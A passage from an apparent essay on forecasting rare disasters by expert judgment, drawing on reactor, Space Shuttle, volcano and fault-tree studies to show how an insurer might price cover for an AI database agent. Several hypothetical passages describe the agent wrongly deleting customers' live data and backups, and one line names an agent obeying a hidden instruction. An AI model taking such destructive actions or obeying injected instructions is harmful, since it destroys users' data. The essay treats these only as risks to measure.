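Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Bayesian truth serum raised the share of reported flips that were tails from 43% to 47%, removing more than half of the gap from the 50% that honest reporting would give. It also reduced cheating in a dice experiment, though reports there were still far from honest.

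The improvement may have come mostly from the threat of detection. Frank and colleagues told participants that an algorithm from MIT could detect whether they were telling the truth, and did not reveal how it worked. In the dice experiment, also showing one group the scores beside each option made no significant difference to the rolls they reported. People also know how their own coin landed, whereas the main problem with an unseen failure mode is that even an honest expert doesn't know the answer. The method also needs large groups, and no insurer will assemble a thousand people who understand database agents.

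Neither method can therefore replace checking experts' answers against reality. The insurer would do better to score its experts on seed questions using a proper scoring rule, and to ask each one separately, without a reward, what they expect the others to say. An expert who puts the chance at 10% and expects the others to say 0.1% may know something they don't.

### The case against a single probability

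Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability would still leave out too much. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the sides. He thinks ignorance dominates in AI risk.

In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and has to say how likely a star is.

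| What the person wants to know | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: how strongly the evidence supports a star | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
| Plausibility: how far the evidence leaves a star possible | 4/6 | Only two sides certainly have none |
| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three known sides has a star |

Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: the support for the event, the support against it, and ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is one minus the second. He calculates the probability by dividing the support for the event by the total support for and against it, leaving out ignorance.

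Two experts can therefore both report 25% and mean different things. One may hold [0.25, 0.75, 0], perhaps because she has studied hundreds of similar agents and a quarter of them deleted data. Her belief and plausibility are both 25%. Another may hold [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] after reading one unclear incident report. His belief is 0.1% and his plausibility is 99.7%. Lohn uses the same arithmetic to show that groups of sceptics and worried experts could have the same belief even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

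Lohn also cites Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, who has written that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk" and that uncertainty should take its place. The safety standards guide and the EU's code both pair probability with severity. Aven was writing about risk in general, and he thinks some current approaches mislead decision-makers. The two 25% answers could mislead them because they would look identical in a table of risks, even though one rests on hundreds of cases and the other on almost nothing.

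Harford objects to how people use the numbers. AI researchers now publicly share their estimates of P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford quotes one Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. Forecasts can also serve as small talk or bids for attention, and Harford doubts that trading them is a good way to start a conversation about regulating AI. His criticism is fair when a number has no definition and isn't tied to a decision, but it applies much less to an insurer that needs to set a premium.

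### The Bayesian reply

An insurer must set a premium as a single number. With the second expert's figures and a possible loss of 10 million dollars, it could charge 10,000 dollars based on belief or 9.97 million based on plausibility. The lower premium would be reckless, and nobody would pay the higher one. If the insurer charges 2.5 million, before any margin, it is acting as if the probability were 25%. It could instead adopt a rule for ranges. Giving plausibility a quarter of the weight and belief three-quarters, for example, also produces 25%, but someone has to choose those weights.

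Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. *Improving judgments of existential risk* considers the proposal to make institutions robust against extreme shocks without estimating how likely the shocks are. Such protection is very expensive, so governments have to set priorities, which requires probabilities. Even *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that governments must prioritize, noting that they don't worry much about alien invasions. A range is enough only when every value in it leads to the same decision, for example when even the plausibility, its upper bound, is below the insurer's limit.

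Bayesians can also express ignorance without leaving probability theory, by giving a distribution over frequencies. Take the half-seen die again. Suppose that, before seeing any sides, a person considered every possible long-run share of stars equally likely. After seeing one star and two blanks, she would give these probabilities to the total number of stars:

| Stars on the die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
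|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 29% | 34% | 26% | 11% |

The lowest and highest possible frequencies, 1/6 and 4/6, equal Lohn's belief and plausibility. The distribution also shows how likely the values in between are, and its average gives a 37% chance of a star on the next roll.

The two experts who say 25% can differ in the same way. The first might give the failure rate a distribution that carries as much weight as 100 observations, and the second one that carries as much weight as a single observation. If another comparable agent then fails, the first expert's estimate rises from 25% to about 26%, and the second's rises to 62.5%. An insurer that covers a single agent for a year has the same expected loss in both cases. An insurer that covers a thousand similar agents faces a much greater risk of very large losses under the second expert's distribution, because nearly all of the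 agents might fail, and it also has much more to gain from paying for another study first.

Lohn answers part of this well. The 37% depends on the starting assumption, and would be 42% if each hidden side were assumed to have an even chance of a star. The range from 1/6 to 4/6 needs no such assumption. The choice of assumption makes little difference when three sides are hidden, but it determines almost all of the estimate when ignorance is 99.6% of the total. A distribution over failure rates also covers only the failures the expert had in mind when she gave it.

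But pooling belief and plausibility raises the same problem as pooling probabilities. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remainder of each expert's answer represents ignorance, Dempster's rule, a standard formula, combines the answers into a belief of 32%, higher than either. If the remainder represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the same rule gives 4.2%. Like extremizing, the rule assumes that the experts have separate evidence. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming. His main aim is to communicate risk better, and he doesn't claim that people judge belief and plausibility more accurately than probability.

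He recommends that we keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the failure will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The insurer should ask both additional questions, because they take a few minutes to answer and would distinguish the expert with hundreds of cases from the one with a single report. The insurer should price the policy from the distribution over rates. For the expert whose range ran from 0.00125 to 2 deletions a year, it would use the 17% and print the range beside it, so that readers can see she was unsure of the rate by a factor of 1,600.

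## The record on reactors, spacecraft, volcanoes and other rare hazards

The insurer could use its 17% with more confidence if earlier estimates of rare disasters had turned out about right. Engineers and scientists have produced such estimates since the 1950s, and some can now be compared with what happened. But analysts calculated some of the best-known figures from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and managers adopted others as targets. Because these figures did not come from expert elicitation, their record is only indirect evidence of how well a panel can estimate such probabilities.

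### The 1975 estimate for reactors

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes early attempts to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. Some experts consulted for a 1957 US Atomic Energy Commission report refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that the probability could be known. In the mid-1960s, a contractor calculated a probability between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year. The commission found this impossibly optimistic and attributed the error to common causes, such as a maintenance mistake that disables two pumps at once. A stolen password could similarly defeat all the database agent's safeguards.

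The first full calculation of reactor accident risk was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years. They drew event trees, which start from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. They estimated each system's chance of failing with fault trees, which trace the failure back to broken components and human errors. Adding up the branches that ended in a melted core gave a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). They put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way, which for a core melt means 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Judgment filled some gaps, but most of the inputs were failure data, so the accuracy of the figure is mainly a test of the calculation method rather than expert judgment.

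In 1978, seven reviewers led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the study's method but concluded that the study "greatly understated" its error bounds. It covered only two reactors, both at full power, and did not deal properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison with operating experience, disputed the reviewers' verdict and argued that the central estimate could be too low by a factor of four at most.

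Two months after the NRC's withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The study had foreseen the type of accident. It had found that small leaks of coolant mattered more than engineers had thought, and a small leak is what started the melting. But it contained no sequence in which operators, misled by their instruments, turned off the pumps they needed. (It had also analysed another manufacturer's reactor.)

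### Expected and observed core melts

A simple test is to count the core melts since then. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2012 count by the physicist Thomas Cochran of 15,400 reactor-years of operation worldwide. More than 400 reactors have been operating since, so the total is now about 21,000. At a rate of 1 core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 1.05. The observed number depends on which events are counted as core melts.

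| What counts | Events | Observed rate | Ratio to the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 2.9 |
| Reactors: the same, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 4,200 | 4.8 |
| Reactors, with six more cases of core damage at older or experimental plants | 11 | 1 in 1,900 | 10.5 |
| US water-cooled power reactors only: Three Mile Island | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |

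The last row uses about 5,000 reactor-years, because Siu and colleagues counted 3,840 for the United States and just under a hundred reactors have been running there since that count.

If the 1975 estimate were right for all the world's reactors, there would be a 9% chance of three or more independent accidents and a 0.5% chance of five or more. The second figure makes the evidence against the estimate look too strong, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. The counts of three accidents and five reactors are both within the study's factor-of-five uncertainty, though the count of five is only just within it. The count of eleven is outside it, but includes gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors, which the study left out.

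The American count is the fairest test of the 1975 estimate because it covers the kind of plant that the study described. If the estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year were right, the chance of at least one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years would be 22%, so Three Mile Island is only weak evidence against it. The estimate was probably too low by a factor of a few, but half a century of operation is not enough to establish even that firmly.

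The observed accident rate also depends on the period chosen. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, a rate four times the 1975 figure. For the first 4,000 reactor-years, which include Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, they put the ratio at ten. The higher ratio is less reliable, because a count that stops soon after an accident usually gives a high rate.

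#### The dispute after Fukushima

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, critics complained that calculated probabilities of a meltdown were far below the actual rate of meltdowns. Estimates from simple counts ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year, while the calculated probabilities for 61 American reactors averaged about 1 in 20,000. A 1975 study had arrived at the same figure, but Siu and colleagues consider the match largely a coincidence because that study gave no figures for the contribution of earthquakes, fires and floods.

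In their reply for the NRC, Siu and colleagues object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable. Even among American boiling-water reactors, the calculated probabilities differ by a factor of 20, and many plants have changed since Three Mile Island. They accept that analysts should re-examine their models when counts and calculations differ widely, but they do not think a regulator can judge the safety of a particular plant from a worldwide count.

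They are right about the particular plant. But defenders of a calculation can point to improvements after any accident, so the calculation can't be tested unless someone writes down how the improved plants should perform. Siu and colleagues did give such a figure, a 5% chance of a core melt somewhere in the United States within ten years if nothing changed. None has happened. Under their estimate, the chance of ten years without a core melt was 95%. At the rate in Cochran's count, 4 in 10,000 per reactor-year, it was about 67% for a fleet of 100 reactors, so ten more years of a whole country's experience did little to settle the dispute.

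#### Where experts supplied the numbers

The NRC relied on formal elicitation in its 1990 study of five plants, known as NUREG-1150. Panels of specialists gave probability distributions for quantities that could not be determined from data or computer models, such as the pressure at which a containment building would burst. Analysts averaged the answers with equal weights and used the averages in the study's calculations. According to Bartel, the results resembled those of 1975 but showed the plants to be safer. The absence of a meltdown at these plants is almost no evidence for the estimates, because even at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, five reactors running for 36 years would have less than a 1% chance of one.

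The inputs to these calculations provide a better test of expert judgment. Early risk assessments relied on experts to estimate the frequency of initiating events, the initial troubles that can lead to an accident. Siu and colleagues report that these estimates proved too high as records accumulated, so the experts had erred on the side of caution. This suggests that experts don't always play down risks, but the events were common enough to count, and the experts could have erred in the other direction on rarer ones.

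### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Analysts who have too few accidents to count can use precursors, events that would have become accidents if something else had also gone wrong. For example, the 2011 tsunami flooded Fukushima Daini as well as the plant a few miles away that melted down. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, and the operators kept the reactors under control.

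Precursor analysis turns such events into a rate. For each precursor $i$ in the record, the analyst estimates $c_i$, the probability that an event like it would have ended in core damage. The sum of these probabilities, divided by the reactor-years $T$ in which the precursors occurred, gives the estimated accident rate:

$$\text{rate}\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_i c_i$$

For example, ten events that each had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to an accident and one that had a 1 in 10 chance add up to 0.2 expected accidents. Over 1,000 reactor-years, that is a rate of 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, even though no accident has happened.

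Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues applied this method to the American fleet in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018). They found that the rate was high before Three Mile Island and fell by a factor of about 100 afterward, which they attribute to new equipment and lessons from the accident. For the 1970s, they cite an NRC estimate of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, 46 times the figure in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1, although its relief valve might have closed and prevented the meltdown. For recent decades, the precursors support rates below 1 in 10,000 at American plants, and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000 at the best ones.

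The critics and the defenders of the calculations may both be partly right. A core-melt rate of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year cannot describe the industry's whole history, because it implies 0.15 melts in 15,000 reactor-years, and five reactors actually melted. It could still describe a well-protected plant today.

Precursor analysis is not fully independent of the calculations it checks, because the $c_i$ usually come from the same kind of model. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010. An analyst can at least see those events in the operating record and judge them separately. The estimates are much rougher outside the United States, where Wheatley and colleagues had to infer the probabilities from each event's severity score.

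### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two, Challenger on the 25th flight in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman compared the probabilities that people at NASA gave for losing a vehicle and its crew in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

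Neither figure came from a structured elicitation, and the managers' figure was not really a forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reports testimony by NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, that one failure in 100,000 uses was a "design objective" for the boosters, the solid-fuel rockets that help lift the Shuttle. Other people had also analyzed the risk, and Benjamin and colleagues compare several of their analyses. The table shows how likely two or more losses in 135 flights would be if each estimate were right.

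| Estimate | Loss per flight | Expected losses | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins analysis, upper figure | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.8% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| Weatherwax analysis | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

The flight record rules out the managers' figure but can't distinguish between the two highest estimates, because a loss rate of 1 in 35 would still produce two or fewer losses about a quarter of the time. The engineers deserve less credit than they usually get, because Feynman reported their estimate after Challenger, when one loss in 25 flights was public knowledge. The fair test is the 110 flights that followed. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 implies 1.1 losses over those flights, and one occurred, which is a good match but rests on a single event.

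#### Data that NASA set aside

NASA had better evidence than its managers used. Feynman cites a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, after allowing for early design errors, and that a rate below 1 in 100 was possible with special care.

Weeks before the Challenger accident, a federal safety panel estimated the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, using the record of 1,903 launches. NASA officials told Congress that they mistrusted the calculation because it ignored better designs and the extra safety margins for crewed flight. This was a reasonable objection to the raw failure rate, but the panel's estimate was already much lower than that rate, and the objection did not justify lowering it by a further factor of 100.

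Organisational pressure also affected the studies themselves. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes a study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for solid-fuel boosters, but NASA "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. An Air Force review noted that the analysts had gathered data and then disregarded them, "apparently per sponsor direction". Pooling rules and scoring methods cannot correct an estimate that the sponsor has already chosen.

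NASA had some reason to distrust such analyses. According to Jones, one for the Apollo programme gave less than a 5% chance of success. The administrator feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Six crews then landed on the Moon and returned safely. Either the analysis was far too pessimistic or the effort it prompted made the flights much safer, or probably both. But NASA stopped making these estimates when it could have looked for the error in the bad one.

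#### The retrospective estimates

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used knowledge from 30 years of flights to calculate the shuttle's risk at each stage of the programme, given its design at the time. According to a newspaper summary quoted by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, the risk was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on the next 16 and 1 in 90 by the end. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a slightly lower figure for the first flight, 1 in 12.

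On the newspaper's figures, the first 25 flights should have produced 2.6 losses on average, and there was a 25% chance of one or none. NASA was therefore somewhat lucky, or the retrospective figures are somewhat too high. They come from a model that analysts built after seeing which parts had failed, so nobody should mistake them for a forecast that an expert panel could have made in 1981. (NASA's analysts later used the difference to work out margins for unknown risks.)

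Successful flights alone did not make the Shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk fell little over the first 25 flights, because nobody had addressed the main dangers, and then fell in steps after the accidents. The risk also rose when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank. More debris then struck the vehicle, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this raised total risk by about 80%.

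#### Fourteen warnings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up because a seal in one of its boosters failed. Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists booster seal problems on 14 of the 24 flights before the accident. Johnson also lists nine flights with heat-shield damage on re-entry before Columbia's heat shield failed.

The managers' figure of 1 loss in 100,000 flights implies 0.00024 expected losses over 24 flights. In a precursor analysis, this means the 14 seal problems had an average chance of at most 1 in 58,000 of destroying the vehicle, even if seals were the only danger. An engineer who put that chance at only 1 in 50 would have expected the seals alone to destroy a vehicle about once in 86 flights.

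The managers drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. On one earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a depth of one third of its radius, and tests showed that a seal would fail only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. A record of near misses helps only if its readers treat each one as a partial failure.

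### Volcanoes, ice sheets and biological attacks

The best test of the Classical Model on a dangerous system comes from Montserrat, a Caribbean island where the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995. Scientists there used the model during the crisis, and from 1997 a panel met regularly to give probabilities for the months ahead. Its members estimated, for example, the probability that the lava dome would collapse and send hot gas and rock down a particular valley. They learned the outcomes within about a year and then faced similar questions again.

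Wadge and Aspinall (2014), in *A review of volcanic hazard and risk-assessment praxis*, scored the panel's forecasts with the Brier score. More than 80% of the forecasts about life-threatening events did better than a reference forecast. Wadge and Aspinall had both taken part in the assessments, and the strength of the result depends on how good the reference forecast was. Still, the panel was answering real target questions about a real danger, whereas nearly all the other tests of the Classical Model use held-out seed questions. The test covers only events that were reasonably likely within a year, not the panel's estimates for much rarer eruptions.

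Two expert panels used the same model to estimate how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100, which nobody can check soon. *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (Bamber and Aspinall, 2013) reported a median of 29 centimetres and a 95% quantile of 84 centimetres. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) reported separate estimates for two levels of warming. With 2°C of warming, the median was 26 centimetres and the 95% quantile was 81 centimetres. With 5°C, the median was 51 centimetres and the 95% quantile was 178 centimetres.

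The similarity between the 2013 figures and those for 2°C does not show that either panel was right, since the experts had read much of the same research. Measurements of ice loss before 2100 can show whether the early part of a forecast is on course, but the 178 centimetres depends on ice collapsing in ways that may begin only late in the century. For now, the evidence for the panels' figures is the experts' performance on seed questions, though the weights given to experts can depend heavily on which seed questions are chosen.

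Experts on biological weapons had no scores or feedback on the accuracy of their forecasts. In a Delphi study, 59 of them estimated the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015, *Assessing the bioweapons threat*). The average was about 58%, but even after the experts had seen one another's answers, their estimates ranged from 1% to 100%.

No such attack is publicly known to have happened. If the average answer of 58% was right, there was a 42% chance of no attack, so the outcome is only weak evidence against the panel as a whole. It does show that anyone who answered 100% was wrong. The wide spread of answers was the most useful result, because a government that saw only the average would have thought the experts knew more than they evidently did.

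### What the better cases had, and what AI deployment has

These cases differ in four ways that could explain why some estimates did better than others.

| Case | Feedback | Recorded near misses | Stability of the system | Pressure on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Frequent on components, rare on core melts | Many | Fairly stable, with changes after accidents | Some, from supporters of nuclear power |
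| Space Shuttle | After every flight | Many, but managers took them as reassurance | Redesigns and new materials | Strong |
| Montserrat | Within about a year | Many | Changeable, but nobody redesigned it | Some, since evacuations are costly |
| Ice sheets | Partial until 2100 | Measured ice loss | Changing as the climate warms | Some |
| Biological attack | Almost none | Few | Attackers adapt | Hard to tell |
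| Database agent | Daily on small errors, none on the loss itself | Potentially many | Changes with every update | Strong |

These cases are few and were not chosen at random. Montserrat had the best results, but it also had several advantages at once, so we cannot tell from the record which of them mattered most. The Shuttle case shows that feedback and near misses are not enough to produce good estimates when managers have already settled on the answer.

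Experts would get plenty of feedback on their forecasts of the database agent's small errors. They could check these forecasts within a week, much sooner than the volcano panel learned its answers, and would get better at judging such errors. But they would get no feedback on their forecasts of a simultaneous loss of data and backups until it happened.

Precursors can partly fill that gap, and they may be the agent's greatest advantage over ice sheets and biological attacks. Suppose the logs for the first year show 30 occasions when the agent wrongly deleted live data but the backups survived, and four when it deleted the backups but the live data survived. The panel judges that the first kind would have become a complete loss one time in 500, and the second kind one time in 50. The expected number of losses is then

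$$\frac{30}{500}+\frac{4}{50}=0.14$$

a year, which means a 13% chance of at least one. The experts have judged probabilities of 1 in 50 and 1 in 500 instead of one in many millions per task. Staff can also rehearse some of these situations on copies of the data to see how often the backups survive.

The method depends on complete logs. If the hosting company records only the cases customers complain about, its logs will omit most of the four deleted backups, because nobody complains about losing a backup they did not need. The method also gives no information about a failure that destroys everything at once, with no partial failure before it.

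The agent's worst disadvantage is that it keeps changing, which violates premise 5. Reactors stayed much the same for years at a time, yet applying the precursor rate of the 1970s to the plants of the 1990s would still have been wrong by a factor of about 100. When the hosting company installs a new model in March, nobody knows whether the old near misses overstate or understate the new risk. The Freon change shows that a modification made for unrelated reasons can raise the risk, so the company should start a new count and ask the panel again after each update.

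There is also likely to be strong pressure for a low figure, because the developer wants to release its model and the hosting company wants affordable cover. The insurer can protect itself by checking any low figure against the near misses. If the company claims that the annual chance of a loss is below 1% and the logs contain 34 near misses, it is implying that each had, on average, less than a 1 in 3,400 chance of becoming a complete loss. The insurer can show the logs to a few database administrators who don't work for the company and ask whether they believe that.

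## Failure modes missing from the list

The insurer can learn from near misses, but its estimate also has to cover causes that nobody on the panel has thought of. Premise 4 was that the list of failure modes is nearly complete. If it isn't, the experts could add a figure for "anything else", but the accuracy of that figure would depend on how well they judge what the list leaves out. Three psychologists tested how well people do this in 1978, using the example of a car that would not start.

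### The car that would not start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears*, two years after first publishing it. They showed students a fault tree of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to divide 100 such failures among its branches. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The researchers warned every group in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

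Students who noticed that failures were missing from the tree should have counted them under "all other problems". The table compares the share they gave that branch with the share it should have received, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share due to "other" | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
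| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. On the same pruned tree, however, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students moved 16%. Only 29 mechanics took part, including the 13 who saw the full tree, so the difference could be chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still adjusted too little.

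The share that "other" should have received is based only on the answers of people who saw more branches. Nobody compared it with repair records, and the 7.8% that students gave to "other" on the full tree may itself have been too low.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If the developer gives the panel a short list of failure modes, the experts may therefore underestimate the total probability of failure as well as the share that belongs to "anything else", and an underestimated total is more worrying for the insurer.

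### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation in 1994, called support theory. In this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a support $s$, the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that $A$ rather than $B$ is true is

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

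If $A$ covers two separate possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, then naming them usually adds support:

$$s(A)\le s(A_1)+s(A_2)$$

People tend to assign a lower probability to "the agent destroys a customer's data" than to "the agent destroys a customer's data because it misread a request, obeyed a hidden instruction or mistook one database for another, or for some other reason". Naming the causes reminds them of some they had overlooked and makes the rest easier to imagine.

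The students' answers fit the theory well. Under the theory, removing a branch should leave the ratios between the remaining named branches unchanged. On the full tree, students blamed the battery 1.4 times as often as the fuel system and 3.5 times as often as the engine. On the first pruned tree, the ratios were 1.4 and 3.7. But relative to the battery, "all other problems" got only 18% of the support that those causes got when the tree named most of them. The mechanics' answers fit less well, since their ratio of battery to fuel problems fell by half.

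Other possible explanations call for different remedies. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three. If the missing causes don't come to mind (availability), the analyst should have each expert write a list before seeing anyone else's. If people stretch the named branches to cover the missing causes (ambiguity), the branches need sharper definitions. If people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility), the analyst should tell the panel who drew it and how long that took.

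Unpacking can also make estimates too high. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which people estimated the annual number of American deaths from 41 causes, after learning the figure for motor accidents. For the ten rarest causes, which included botulism and tornadoes, the estimates add up to about 1,800 deaths a year, while the true total was about 200. An analyst who asks about ten exotic failure modes and adds up the answers could make a similar mistake. Analysts can measure how much the list affects the answer by asking half the panel for the total before they see any list, then comparing the two halves.

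### NASA's margin for unknown risks

Engineers have tried to measure from experience how much risk is missing from their calculations. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early risk of several complex systems with the part that came from known causes. The rest came from what they call unknown and underappreciated risks, which are causes that a calculation leaves out or rates too low.

| System | Early total risk divided by risk from known causes |
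|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | About 10 |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle before its 25th flight | About 5 |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 |
| US Army equipment | About 3 |
| Delta rocket | About 1 |

Delta did well because its engineers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that kept failing. Across 19 rocket families, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. The risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each problem after it caused a failure.

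These ratios are less reliable than they look. For the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues approximated what analysts would have believed beforehand by taking Hamlin's retrospective estimates and replacing the early figures for booster failures and debris strikes with much lower modern ones. For most of the rockets, nobody had calculated the risk, so the known part had to come from the failure record itself.

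From this evidence, Benjamin and colleagues suggest margins to add to a calculated risk before a system first operates:

| Conditions | Margin, as a multiple of the calculated risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | 0 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ranked above cost | About 1 |
| New system with some of the problems in the next row | About 2 |
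| Significant time pressure, new technology, top-down management, cost or schedule ranked at least level with safety | About 4 |
| Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond experience, safety ranked well below cost or schedule | Up to 9 |

A margin of 4 makes the total five times the calculated figure. If the panel's listed failure modes add up to a 2% chance of a deletion, the insurer would use 10%, or 20% with the largest margin.

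The conditions in the last two rows seem much like those in the AI industry, and time pressure and new technology are not specific to rockets. The insurer could reasonably treat a factor of five as a reminder that 2% is probably too low, but should not treat it as a measurement of how far off the estimate is.

The Shuttle's ratio mostly reflects dangers that people had noticed but underestimated. Engineers already knew about the seals and the foam, and Benjamin and colleagues say that testing had largely eliminated the true unknowns before the first flight. Testing is much less likely to do that for a general-purpose model.

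The margins also assume that the calculated results agree with those for similar systems that have a long record and full risk assessments of their own. No such systems exist for database agents. The unit does not carry over either, because an agent that handles a million tasks a year completes 125 of them in little more than an hour, which is too soon to say that its risk has levelled off.

The most serious problem is that missing causes can make a panel underestimate a very small risk by a huge factor. Before the 25th Shuttle flight, a calculation of the known risks would have given a few percent. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, the total could not have been more than a few dozen times higher. But if the panel calculates a risk of 1 in a million and has forgotten a single cause with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the true total is about a thousand times the calculated one. For risks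 that small, the insurer needs to add an amount for missing causes instead of multiplying the calculated risk.

### A branch for unknown causes

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, show how to add one. Dezfuli also worked on the margins. They give the fault tree an extra branch called "unknown failure causes" and work out its size from a separate judgment about the system as a whole. If $P_T$ is the probability of failure from any cause and $P_K$ is the probability from the listed causes, and listed and unlisted failures are independent, the extra branch has probability

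$$P_U=\frac{P_T-P_K}{1-P_K}$$

Experts have to judge a system's overall probability of failure from experience with similar systems. Launch vehicles, for example, have never done much better than 1 failure in 200 launches, so Everett and Dezfuli would doubt any calculation that put a new vehicle's probability of failure below 1 in 500.

The insurer has something similar. The 34 near misses in the previous section implied a 13% chance of a complete loss, and that figure did not depend on what had caused each one. Suppose the panel's listed failure modes add up to only 5%. The branch for unlisted causes is then

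$$\frac{0.13-0.05}{1-0.05}\approx 8\%$$

so the list would cover less than half of the risk. The analyst can check this by trying to match each near miss to a listed failure mode. If most of them match, the list is probably fine and the experts have set some of its probabilities too low.

If the listed causes added up to more than 13%, the formula would give a negative number. Everett and Dezfuli treat that as a sign that the two estimates rest on conflicting assumptions. They also let the overall judgment change once the calculation is available, depending on how complete the experts think the calculation is. The experts must then put a number on completeness, which the car experiment showed people are bad at doing.

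If the last three incidents all took the hosting company by surprise, its engineers have good reason to think that their list of failure modes is incomplete, even if they have no idea of the total risk. Everett and Dezfuli therefore go too far when they argue that anyone without a view of the total has no grounds for suspecting unknown causes.

### Counting the types seen only once

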